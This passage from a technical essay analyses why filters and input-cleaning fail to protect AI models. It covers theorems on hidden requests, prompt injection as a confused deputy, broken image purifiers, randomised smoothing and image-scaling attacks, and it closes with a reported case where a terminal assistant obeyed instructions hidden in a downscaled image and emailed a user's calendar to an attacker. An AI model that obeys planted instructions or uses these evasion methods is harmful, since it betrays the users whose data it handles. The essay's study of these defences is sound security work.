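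3. The model works back from the words to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one, but the model has more time, so it can solve the puzzle and read the request.

The formal theorem states that, for an ordinary model $M$, there is a modified model $M'$ that behaves like $M$ on nearly all innocent prompts but also carries out hidden requests. Somebody would have to build the decoding routine of step 3 into $M'$. The theorem does not imply that the shop's assistant, or any model on the market, extracts encrypted instructions from the word choice of polite emails.

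Ball and colleagues concede that their model may be contrived, but reply that cryptographers have seen contrived weaknesses lead to real thefts, such as a 2016 attack on programs running on the Ethereum blockchain that cost over 60 million dollars. This is a reason for caution but not evidence about existing models. The theorem does rule out a general method, guaranteed to work for every model, for building filters that take little compute. A company that can't inspect the model it buys therefore can't get full assurance from such a filter alone.

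The proof also requires innocent prompts to vary enough to carry the hidden bits. Free-text email easily does, but a menu of three card types carries less than two bits, too few for a puzzle. The same distinction between structured and unstructured input therefore follows here from a different argument.

The theorem also depends on the limit on the filter's computing time. Ball and colleagues think this limit is realistic, because a filter as powerful as the model would need about as much computation and raise the same doubts about whether to trust it. Other versions of their theorem cover any filter that runs in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for a practical program, but they assume a model that in effect helps the attacker, either by sharing a secret key with them or by publishing a key for attackers to use.

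The shop could instead check what the assistant does with the email. Ball and colleagues also proved that for every model there is a modified version, and a measure of harm, for which no efficient filter can pick out the harmful outputs, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The measure of harm is as artificial as the modified model, since it depends on solving a puzzle hidden in the output. Ball and colleagues point out that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. A refund larger than the price of the kettle is easy to recognise. The theorem would matter more to someone checking a complicated business plan for hidden discrimination against certain clients.

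Paraphrasing each email before the assistant reads it would scramble the word choices that carry the hidden bits. But Ball and colleagues show that a hidden request can survive a given class of edits if someone has a watermark (a concealed statistical mark in generated text) that survives the same edits. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove a broader-sounding result, that no filter that rewrites prompts can at once treat similar prompts similarly, leave safe prompts unchanged and make every prompt safe.

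A simple case shows why, and also shows that relaxing the requirements slightly may avoid the problem. Suppose prompts lie along a line from 0 to 1, harm rises steadily along it, and everything below 0.5 is safe. A filter that leaves all safe prompts where they are, and makes no sudden jumps, must also leave the prompt at exactly 0.5 where it is, and that prompt isn't safe. But a filter that moves everything above 0.4 down to 0.4 makes no jumps and makes every prompt safe, although it alters the safe prompts between 0.4 and 0.5. Bhatt and colleagues need a further condition on how steeply harm rises to prove that clearly unsafe prompts get through. Their theorem also doesn't cover filters that simply reject a prompt.

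Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) claim in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that every filter with a limited number of queries to the model lets some harm through. This can't be right as stated, because a filter that refuses everything lets no harm through.

### One stream of tokens

David C addresses prompt injection directly, with an argument rather than a theorem. The argument is that a language model only ever predicts the next token, so it has no place for text that it will store but never act on.

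David C therefore suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" rather than treating prompt injection as a kind of code injection. A confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges on that party's behalf. For example, the assistant can issue refunds and a customer can't, so a customer who hides an instruction in an email to get an undeserved refund is exploiting a confused deputy. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making it check whose request it is carrying out. David C argues that nobody can repair a language model in this way, and that developers should reduce the risk, limit the damage, and consider not using a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

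The model's output is "only ever next token", but the calculation behind it can depend on anything in the sequence, including a marker showing where the email begins. Computer memory also holds programs and data as the same kind of numbers, and attackers have long exploited this. Engineers can sometimes add a distinction that a technology originally lacked. David C mentions a feature of ARM processors that tags memory according to its purpose and enforces the separation. Separation is harder for the assistant because it is useful only if the email's contents affect what it does, whereas a processor can block a piece of data from running without examining its contents.

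One could object that the markers and training that David C counts as overlays do tell the model where text came from. Chat models, for example, receive role markers that show whether a section comes from the developer, the user, a tool or the model itself. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides evidence for both this objection and a good reply to it.

Ye and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal state at a given token and estimate the token's role. They wrapped the same passages of web text in each of five role markers so that the probes would learn only about the markers. They then tried the probes on a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The markers did leave a trace that the probes could read, since on average the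 reasoning tokens got an 85% probability of being reasoning, compared with 3% for the user's words and 5% for the model's answers.

Next they removed the markers. Although the probes had learned from markers alone, the reasoning passages still scored 83% as reasoning. Then they put the whole conversation inside user markers, as if a user had typed all of it. The reasoning passages scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text, so the style of the writing outweighed the marker. In a separate set of 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the share that succeeded rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where they measured the most.

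Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles doesn't exist inside the model, but probes of this kind can't establish that. The probes detect a pattern that distinguishes the markers on neutral web text. The model might also record the marker in another form, which a probe trained on text with conflicting style and markers could find. David C's argument requires only the weaker claim that training gives the marker some influence but doesn't ensure that it prevails when the wording of an email conflicts with it. In a parameterised query, the wording of the input has no influence on whether the database treats it as an instruction.

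### The inseparability theorem

Pant, Lohani and Kumar tried to formalise a similar idea mathematically in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, a June 2026 preprint. All three are independent researchers, and the preprint lists no journal or conference.

Let $Z$ be the model's internal representation of a piece of text, either the vector for a single token or a hidden state, which the model computes from a token and its context. Let $P$ be the distribution of $Z$ for trusted text and $Q$ its distribution for untrusted text. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under $P$ and $Q$. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

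Suppose someone sees only $Z$ and has to guess where the text came from, when both sources are equally likely beforehand. The best strategy is to name the source that makes $Z$ more probable. This goes wrong whenever the less probable source was the real one, so the error is

$$P_e^\star = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_z \min\big(P(z),Q(z)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1-\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\big).$$

If a feature appears in 99% of trusted representations and 1% of untrusted ones, and nothing else distinguishes them, TV is 0.98 and the error is 1%. The formula is a standard result in statistics, and it gives zero error only if $P$ and $Q$ don't overlap.

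Developer and user text do overlap at the level of single tokens. The word "refund" starts out as the same vector whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. Pant and colleagues compared collections of system prompts, the standing instructions that developers write, with ordinary user messages. Between 61.5% and 82.3% of the distinct tokens in the prompts also appeared in the messages, depending on how the model splits text into tokens. But nobody would try to tell who wrote a text from single words out of context. The relevant vectors are the hidden states deeper in the model, which depend on the preceding text, including any role markers.

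Pant and colleagues assume the overlap for hidden states. They argue that complete separation would leave a model unable to process user text in the same space as instructions. This doesn't follow, because a vector could carry a permanent label in one coordinate and the meaning of the text in the others. They also object that attackers can forge role markers by typing them. The shop's software could prevent that by never converting a stranger's text into the reserved marker tokens, much as Su and Wassermann could escape any of their markers found in the input. Each token's position between genuine markers would then show exactly where it came from. Whether the later layers preserve that information would have to be measured.

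Pant and colleagues measured a different quantity, called maximum mean discrepancy. They ran 300 instruction texts and 300 user messages through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, and compared the hidden states. The discrepancy was 0.61 at the input, 0.91 at layer 8 and 0.76 at layer 31, which they interpret as a partial separation that fades before the model produces its output. However, these figures can't establish an overlap, because two tight clusters that lie close together without touching have a small mean discrepancy but a total variation distance of 1. The two sets of texts differed in subject and style as well as source. Ye and colleagues isolate provenance much better by putting identical passages inside different markers.

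Suppose the overlap is real, though, and TV is 0.98. The 1% error is an average over single representations of typical text, so it doesn't mean that one malicious email in a hundred succeeds. Mistaking the source of a customer's "thank you", for example, does no harm. If errors were independent, the chance of mislabelling all 20 tokens of a planted instruction would be $0.01^{20} = 10^{-40}$. In practice they won't be independent, and attackers don't write typical text and can keep rephrasing until something lands in the overlap. Pant and colleagues give a version of the formula for an attacker who chooses the distribution of untrusted text. They expect the error to rise towards one half, no better than tossing a coin, as the attacker's resources grow, but they don't prove it.

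An attack can also succeed without a labelling error, or fail despite one. The assistant might correctly recognise that an instruction came from an email and still follow it, or mistake it for the developer's and still decline. The 1% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the attack success rate.

The main theorem in the paper concerns a property that Pant and colleagues call semantic-faithful control. A model has it if decisions such as refusing a request or authorising a tool depend only on the meaning of the untrusted text and never on how the sender encodes that meaning. The proof combines three points:

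- untrusted text influences these decisions;
- guesses about provenance are sometimes wrong;
- training covers only finitely many of the endless ways to express a request.

Training therefore can't guarantee the same decision for an expression it didn't cover.

This is correct as a claim about what examples alone can guarantee, and it applies to almost anything that learns from examples. But the proof ends by inferring "fails" from "not guaranteed", which is invalid. For example, an assistant that had learned from finite training to decline every request, in whatever form, would have the property. A guarantee can also come from a source other than examples. The certified classifiers in Tramèr's comparison learned from a finite set of images, yet their developers could prove that small changes to certain images would never alter the label. Those proofs cover small changes to pixels, not paraphrases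 of an email, but they show that it is possible to prove guarantees about a model with finite training.

Semantic-faithful control also differs from resistance to prompt injection. An assistant would have the property if it obeyed every planted order, however the attacker encoded it, and would lack the property if it ignored every planted order but refused some honest requests because they contained unusual characters. So even a flawless proof that no model of this kind has the property would leave open whether one could resist every injection. Pant and colleagues tried five attacks on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and both models refused all five. The attacks changed the length and phrasing of the replies, which Pant and colleagues concede is not strictly a violation.

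Pant and colleagues limit the theorem to systems that process instructions and untrusted text together, have no tamper-proof means of keeping them apart, and let the same process decide what to do. This excludes models with separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, models that structurally block untrusted text from certain computations, and systems in which an outside program decides whether to use a tool. They also exempt models that attach an unforgeable provenance tag to each token, such as ASIDE, which gives instructions and data different vectors from the first layer onwards. Tags identify untrusted text, but the model still has to learn to act on them, so this exemption is hard to reconcile with their point that even perfect knowledge of where a text came from doesn't stop the text from influencing the model's decisions.

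A program outside the model is a stronger exception. If the shop's payment system caps each refund at the price of the order and pays only to the original card, no email can change either rule, even if it completely misleads the assistant. A misleading email could still cause the assistant to refund a kettle that arrived in perfect condition.

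## Experiments on cleaning images and sound before the model sees them

Escaping lets a database safely store the name O'Reilly unchanged. Researchers have looked for an equivalent for photographs, a step that alters every incoming image slightly to remove an attacker's changes while leaving the pictured object recognisable. If $f$ is the classifier and $g$ is the cleaning step, a shop would label a photograph $x$ with $f(g(x))$ instead of $f(x)$. It could add $g$ to a model it had bought and couldn't retrain.

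Researchers had good reason to expect cleaning the input to work, because Szegedy and colleagues had found that networks tolerate a lot of random noise but fail under tiny changes in a carefully chosen direction. Anything that disturbs the attacker's changes might therefore undo the attack while leaving enough of the picture to classify.

### Rounding and blurring

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, proposed two kinds of cleaning. The first reduces the number of shades a pixel can have. To store a pixel value between 0 and 1 in $i$ bits, they multiply it by $2^i-1$, round to the nearest whole number and divide by $2^i-1$. With one bit, every pixel becomes black or white, and a pixel with the value 0.1 still becomes black if an attacker adds 0.3. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, one-bit rounding raised accuracy against one strong attack from 0% to 100%.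 Accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 99.43% to 99.33%.

Rounding does little against an attacker who changes a few pixels by a lot, so the second method is smoothing. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which removes a single odd pixel. Four attacks of this kind had reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and a two-by-two filter brought it back above 75%. The filter also reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 94.84% to 89.29%, a larger drop than rounding caused.

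Xu and colleagues advised against using either method alone. In their example, an attacker builds an image entirely from the pixel values 0.49 and 0.51. A person sees plain grey, but one-bit rounding turns the image into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose.

Xu and colleagues used the cleaned images to build a detector instead. It runs the classifier on the original image and on several cleaned versions, and rejects the image if the predicted probabilities change by more than a threshold. The threshold was meant to reject about 5% of legitimate images. The detector caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. It did worst against the simplest attack, the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues, catching only 21% of those examples on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues suspected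 that the detector missed them because this attack makes larger changes to the image.

In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018), Sharma and Chen took existing attacks, which search for an image that the model mislabels by a chosen margin, and required a larger margin. If an image has barely crossed into the wrong category, cleaning it restores the correct label, but an image deep inside the wrong category stays mislabelled. One attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 (the share of 100 images that got a wrong label and passed the detector) rose from 32% to 100%, though the attack used no knowledge of the detector. The average straight-line distance from the original image also grew about tenfold, so this result doesn't refute a claim limited to very small changes.

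Warren He and colleagues did use knowledge of the detector in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017). They searched for images that fooled the classifier and kept the detector's measurement below its threshold, and concluded that combining weak defences doesn't produce a strong one. Xu and colleagues reran the attack against a stricter version of their MNIST detector, and it succeeded on 68% of images. Many of the altered images were unrecognisable, and when Xu's team clipped every change to at most 0.3, the success rate fell to 1%. This test is weak because clipping a finished attack removes part of the change it relied on, whereas a fair test would search within the limit from the start.

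Choosing the rounding cutoff at random lowered the 68% to 17%. An attacker who prepared for three cutoffs at once raised it to 46.5%.

### Rebuilding the photograph

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested five ways of transforming ImageNet photographs:

- Cropping and rescaling takes 30 random crops, enlarges them and averages the classifier's answers, so the attacker's changes no longer sit where the attacker put them.
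- Bit-depth reduction rounds each value to three bits.
- JPEG compression throws away small variations in pixel values.
- Total variance minimisation keeps a random selection of pixels and fills in the simplest image that fits them.
- Image quilting replaces each small patch with a similar one from a library of a million patches taken from clean photographs.

Quilting gives the classifier only pixels from clean photographs, which makes it seem the closest equivalent to a parameterised query. But the attacker's pixels still determine which patches the program picks, so the attacker keeps some control over the result.

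The classifier got 76% of unaltered photographs right, and almost none after most of the attacks. Averaging over crops raised accuracy under attack to 40–60%, while quilting and total variance minimisation raised it to 30–40%. Guo and colleagues got better results by training the classifier on transformed images. Their best defence stopped 60% of attacks by someone who knew the model and 90% of attacks by someone who didn't.

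They credited the success to randomness and to steps that have no usable gradient. In the first kind of test, though, the attacker knew everything about the model but didn't know that the images were being cleaned. A test that followed Kerckhoffs's principle would have assumed the attacker knew this too.

### Searching through the cleaning step

An attacker who knows that a defence blurs images can allow for the blur when making adversarial examples. One of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner examined in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* came from a proposal to replace each pixel with the average of a three-by-three square. This blur stopped 80% of the adversarial examples that they had made without taking it into account. But a layer of an image classifier can compute the same average, so Carlini and Wagner treated the blur as an extra first layer and attacked the longer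 network in the usual way. They needed no larger changes to the images than before.

In general, the attacker needs the gradient of the whole system, which the chain rule gives as

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) = J_g(x)^\top\,\nabla f\big(g(x)\big).$$

Here $\nabla f(g(x))$ measures how each cleaned pixel affects the classifier's output, and $J_g(x)$ is a table of how each cleaned pixel responds to each original pixel. The table is easy to compute for a blur, but for rounding its entries are all zero for almost every image, because a tiny change to a pixel nearly always leaves the rounded value the same. An ordinary gradient search then has no direction in which to change the image.

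The attacker can still exploit the rounding despite the zeros. Suppose the shop rounds to three bits, which leaves eight shades about 36 brightness steps apart. A pixel at 100 rounds to 109, even if the attacker raises or lowers it by 8. A pixel at 95 also rounds to 109, but lowering it by 8 makes it round to 73. The cleaning step then turns a change of 8 into a change of 36, and the attacker's only difficulty is finding such pixels.

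In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner solved this with a method they named backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Run the current image through the real cleaning step and then the classifier.
2. Work out which changes to the cleaned pixels would most increase the error.
3. Make those changes to the original pixels, as if the cleaning step had done nothing.
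4. Stay within the perturbation budget, and repeat.

Step 3 is inexact but right on average, because a cleaning function has to satisfy $g(x) \approx x$. If it changed photographs a great deal, the classifier would stop recognising kettles. The attacker can therefore use $x$ as a decent approximation to $g(x)$, and small errors in direction average out over many repetitions. This suggests that the attack will work on many cleaning functions, but doesn't prove that it works on all of them. A function could keep its output close to the original photograph and still respond to small changes in a way that the approximation misses.

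If the defender crops images at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random crops to look for a change that works for most of them. One defence randomly resized and padded each image, and its developers had dismissed a thorough version of this attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried it out and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

They also reduced the strongest of Guo and colleagues' defences to 0% accuracy, at the smallest budget Guo and colleagues had considered, and made the classifier give the label they chose every time. Seven of the nine defences they studied from one 2018 conference relied on hiding the gradient. Their attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. One of the six, PixelDefend, used a generative model to move each image towards more typical ones. Its developers had claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, and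 BPDA reduced this to 9%.

The two defences whose claims held up used adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples instead of cleaning its inputs. The better of the two was 47% accurate on CIFAR-10 against attacks with a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. Putting PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier gave no further protection.

### Looking for a fingerprint

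Some of the ten detectors assumed instead that adversarial examples have a statistical property that distinguishes them from real ones. One group had noticed that adversarial digits differ from real digits in features that hardly vary among the real ones. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to how MNIST was prepared. The pixels around the edge of a real MNIST image are nearly always exactly zero, and the attacks had made them slightly positive. An attacker can avoid detection by leaving those pixels unchanged, and the difference did not appear on CIFAR-10.

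A second detector measured how typical an image's activations were in the network's last hidden layer, on the assumption that those of adversarial examples would be unusual. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial version scored as more typical than the original 80% of the time.

Dropout was the best of the ten detectors. The defender classifies the image repeatedly, switching off random parts of the network each time, and rejects the image if the answers vary too much. A first adaptive attack failed because the detector still caught 60% of the examples. A second attack searched for images that fooled many of these random networks at once and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed changes about five times larger than before, but people still couldn't see them.

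Keeping a detector secret didn't help much either. Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy of one detector on half of the data and attacked the copy. The resulting images fooled a version trained on the other half 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than those needed to fool an undefended model.

These results are good evidence about the defences proposed in 2017 and 2018. Carlini and Wagner tested the defences from the first seven papers on detection, and Athalye and colleagues tested those from one conference that were said, without a proof, to withstand a fully informed attacker, so neither group had picked easy targets. The results are much weaker evidence about defences nobody had thought of yet.

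### Purification with diffusion models

A more serious candidate arrived in 2022. A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps, so it has learned in detail what real images look like. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one as a cleaning step, DiffPure. They first mix the possibly altered photograph $x'$ with random noise $z$,

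$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x' + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,z,$$

where $\alpha$ starts at 1 and falls as they add more noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distribution of altered images steadily closer to the distribution of clean ones. The proof explains why the method might work, but it concerns whole populations of images, and an attacker needs only one image that comes through the process with the wrong label. The noise also has to be strong enough to remove the attacker's changes without removing what the picture shows. This could be difficult for the kettle shop, because a hairline crack is also a small local detail that the noise might erase.

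Testing DiffPure properly is hard because an attacker computing the gradient has to keep track of every denoising step, and the memory needed grows with the number of steps. Nie and colleagues avoided this problem with the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards. In their tests, DiffPure outperformed the best adversarially trained classifiers by up to 5.44 percentage points on CIFAR-10.

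Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, suspected that numerical errors in the adjoint method had weakened the attack. They replaced the long denoising process with a surrogate that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, so they could calculate its gradient directly. They used the surrogate only to find the attack, which they then ran against the real defence. Accuracy under attack fell substantially for most of the defences they tested. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

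| Defence | Earlier attack | Accuracy, earlier attack | Accuracy, direct gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint method | 74.38% | 46.84% |
| GDMP (diffusion) | BPDA | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| ADP (related to diffusion) | BPDA | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DISCO (not diffusion) | BPDA | 47.18% | 0% |

DiffPure's accuracy depended heavily on the attack. It was 81% against BPDA, 64% against AutoAttack, the standard collection of attacks for adversarially trained classifiers, and 47% against the strongest attack. BPDA had defeated the defences of 2018, so a developer might reasonably have taken 81% as a sign of success. Another defence that Lee and Kim tested, SODEF, reduced its underlying classifier's accuracy under attack from 53.69% to 49.28%.

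DiffPure's 47% matches the adversarially trained classifier from 2018 at about the same budget. The two figures come from different networks and attacks, so the match means little, but DiffPure clearly kept some robustness. Lee and Kim also proposed their own purifier, which cleans the input in several rounds with gradually changing noise. It did better than the other purifiers under their attack.

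Attacks and defences have continued to develop in response to each other. *DiffAttack* (2023) presents an attack designed to overcome the unstable gradients, heavy memory use and randomness that had protected diffusion purifiers. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) accepts that earlier work overestimated how much diffusion models improve robustness. Compression is also still in use. *Keep It Real* (2025) studies compressors that produce realistic-looking images and likens them to diffusion purifiers, since both try to return an altered image to the set of natural images. It also criticises an earlier improved defence for having been tested only against the attack that broke its predecessor.

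Testing has improved but still takes a lot of computation. *NADD* (2026), which proposes another diffusion purifier, uses adaptive attacks that average over 20 random runs at each step. To limit the computation, it reports accuracy under attack on 512 images, which gives a score near 50% a margin of error of about four percentage points. That margin is much smaller than the drops in the table, but it is large enough to change which of two competing defences ranks higher. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) leaves its extra cleaning step out of the gradient computation because that step blocks gradients. If the attack still runs the step forwards, this is the same shortcut as BPDA, which Lee and Kim had found too weak for testing several purifiers.

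The most severe recent result comes from DiffBreak, an attack that Kassis and colleagues published in 2025. Instead of fine-grained changes, it makes broad, smooth changes to an image, which a denoiser tends to leave in because they resemble natural variation. *TARO* (2026) reports that two standard diffusion purifiers had 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this attack. This figure isn't comparable with the 47% at 8/255, because the attack has no fixed limit on the change to each pixel. *TARO* also introduces a purifier that held up considerably better, including against attacks prepared on one of the two broken purifiers. Given the history, it would be sensible to wait until somebody else has attacked it before relying on it.

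### Sound

If the shop let customers complain by voicemail, a speech recogniser would turn the recording into text for the assistant. An attacker can calculate how each audio sample affects the transcript, as with pixels in an image, and can choose a whole sentence as the target transcript. Guo and colleagues listed speech recognition among the systems that researchers had attacked with small perturbations.

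Defences for sound resemble those for images. Xu and colleagues cite a 2016 finding that lowering a recording's sampling rate helps against adversarial voice commands. Halving a rate of 16,000 samples per second removes every frequency above 4,000 hertz, including anything the attacker put there. Programs usually do this by taking a weighted average of nearby samples, then keeping every second result. The attacker can therefore treat this step as one more layer of the network, as with blurring an image, and put the changes into the lower frequencies, which speech recognition requires.

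Researchers have also adapted diffusion purification to sound. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) mentions a version of DiffPure that uses a diffusion model for waveforms. This version has the same long chain of denoising steps, so if it scored well, one would have to ask, as Lee and Kim did about images, whether the attacker had an accurate gradient.

If an attacker plays a recording aloud, the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone all alter it before it reaches the recogniser, which can spoil a delicate attack. In principle the attacker can prepare for this by averaging over many simulated rooms, as Athalye and colleagues did with random crops, though the sound may then need larger and more audible changes. An attacker who can send the audio file directly avoids the problem.

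### A guarantee with a small radius

Randomised smoothing offers a proof instead of a test score. The defender makes many copies of a photograph, adds fresh random noise to every value in each copy, classifies them all and outputs the most common label. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label and $p_B$ the probability for the runner-up. No change to the photograph with a straight-line length below

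$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the winner. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so that $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1) \approx -1.28$.

The proof works because the noisy copies form a cloud around the photograph. If the attacker moves the photograph by a distance $r$, the cloud moves by $r$ too, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily when $r$ is small compared with $\sigma$. The worst classifier for the defender divides the labels along a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Even then, the winner's probability falls no lower than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma)$, and the runner-up's rises no higher than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + r/\sigma)$. These two bounds are equal at $r = R$.

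With pixel values from 0 to 1, take $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$. Then

$$R = 0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.64.$$

This guarantee holds however clever the attacker is and however much the attacker knows. No other defence in this section offers this. The guarantee also holds for any classifier $f$, so the defender can build a denoiser into $f$ to handle the added noise, and the guarantee will cover the denoiser too.

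A limit of 0.64 allows only very small changes. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three values by 1 each, which gives a change of length $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$, outside the guarantee. A change of length 0.64 spread evenly over the 150,528 values of the kettle photograph moves each value by less than half a brightness step. On the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, changing every value by the usual 8/255 gives a length of about 1.74, which is also well outside the guarantee.

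More noise would increase $R$ if it didn't also change the probabilities. At $\sigma = 0.5$ the typical disturbance to each value is already half the distance from black to white, and with much more noise the classifier can't recognise the kettle. The alternative is a more confident classifier, but to cover a single black-to-white pixel at the same noise level, $p_A$ would have to be about 0.9997. The defender can only estimate $p_A$ by sampling. To show with 99.9% confidence that it is that high, the classifier would have to give the same label to about 26,000 noisy copies of one photograph, without exception.

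A certified score is also safer to rely on than a tested one, because no attack within the certified budget can lower it. Lee and Kim's strongest attack left DiffPure with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and a better attack could reduce that figure. The certified classifier that Tramèr examined had a proven accuracy of 39% at half that budget.

This kind of guarantee means the label won't change, even if it is wrong. If the classifier confidently mistakes a shadow for a crack, smoothing keeps the wrong label.

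The certified scores and most of the tested ones leave out larger changes, such as a crack painted on with an editing program. They also leave out the picture of somebody else's broken kettle, which contains nothing to clean and in which the classifier would be correct to report a crack. Blurring, compression and purification aim to preserve what a person can see, so if they work as intended, the assistant will still be able to read any instruction written in a photograph.

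## Experiments on inputs that people, filters and models read differently

In the experiments on altered photographs, a person and the classifier received the same pixels, and only the classifier got the label wrong. In practice, other software often processes an input before the model receives it, for example by shrinking a photograph, extracting the text from a web page or turning sound into numbers. An attacker can use any of these steps to give the model something that no person saw or heard. This weakness resembles a parser differential, and several of the attacks below have the same fix, which is to make both sides read the same thing.

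### Pictures that change when they shrink

Many image classifiers accept only one size of picture, such as 224 by 224 pixels, so other software shrinks anything larger. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, showed how to make a picture of a sheep that turns into a picture of a wolf when a program shrinks it. The attacker starts with a source picture $S$ and a small target picture $T$, and looks for the smallest change $\Delta$ that solves

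$$\min \|\Delta\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\mathrm{scale}(S+\Delta)-T\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

The small number $\epsilon$ limits the error in the shrunken picture, not the change to the original. The formula doesn't include the classifier. A perfectly accurate classifier can still report a wolf, because the shrunken picture it receives shows one.

Xiao and colleagues tried this on the image-recognition services of Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent without knowing how any of them shrank pictures. They guessed that each service used a size between 201 and 300 pixels and one of six common methods, which left 600 combinations. Each probe image could test four combinations, so 150 images covered them all in a few minutes. They then took 935 pictures without sheep and altered each one to show a sheep when shrunk. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as the most confident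 label every time. Azure tagged more than 60% of the pictures as sheep with a confidence above 0.9.

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, worked out why this is possible. A scaling program computes each pixel of the small picture from a window of pixels in the large one. If the program shrinks a square picture by a factor $\beta$ in each direction and its window is $\sigma$ pixels wide, the share of the original pixels that it uses is at most

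$$r \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\beta^2}.$$

Suppose the kettle photograph arrives at 1,120 by 1,120 pixels and the shop shrinks it to 224 by 224, so that $\beta = 5$. The simplest method copies one pixel from each 5-by-5 block, so it uses 4% of the photograph. A common method with a window two pixels wide uses at most 16%. The attacker only has to change those pixels, and the rest of the photograph still shows an intact kettle.

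Quiring and colleagues asked 36 people what they could see in such pictures. With two common libraries, OpenCV and TensorFlow, participants missed most of the hidden pictures once the scaling factor exceeded 5. With Pillow, they always spotted the hidden picture when the program used either of the two smoother methods tested. Pillow widens its window as the factor grows, so the attacker has to change far more pixels.

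One fix is area scaling, which averages every pixel under the window with equal weight, though this blurs the picture somewhat. Quiring and colleagues designed attacks against it that always produced the label they wanted, but only by overwriting so much of the source picture that the hidden one became visible. Their other fix keeps the vulnerable scaling method but first replaces each pixel it will use with the median of the surrounding ones. This stopped every standard attack and recovered the original label in at least 99.6% of cases, while unaltered pictures kept their label about 99% of the time. An attacker who knew about the filter had to rewrite so much of the picture that the traces were obvious. The filter takes longer on larger pictures, but it was still almost ten times as fast as the classifier it protected.

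This is a much better record than blurring and compression have against adversarial examples. Quiring and colleagues attribute it to the well-defined structure of scaling, which let them list exactly which pixels matter. A programmer can do something similar with the positions in an SQL query, but nobody can do it for a neural network. Quiring, Müller and Rieck later reported in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) that software can reliably detect attacks that replace the whole picture, even when the attacker knows about the detector.

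However, the fix covers only the scaling step, so the classifier can still mislabel a picture that scaling hasn't replaced with another. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, used the scaler to hide an adversarial perturbation instead of a complete second picture. They tested five defences, including the median filter, and their attack still outperformed an attack on the classifier alone against four of them. Only a filter that picked replacement pixels at random withstood the attack.

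### Shrinking in current products

Language models that accept images usually allow larger ones than the classifiers of 2019 did, but the software around them may still shrink uploads. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits describes hiding written instructions in pictures and testing them on Google's Gemini CLI, an assistant that runs in a programmer's terminal. The company chose a picture with large dark areas, where a person could not see the writing at full size. Shrinking the picture turned the dark background red and left the letters black, which made the writing visible. The assistant followed the instructions and emailed the user's calendar data to an attacker. It could do this without asking the user because the tool that connected it to the calendar approved every action by default.

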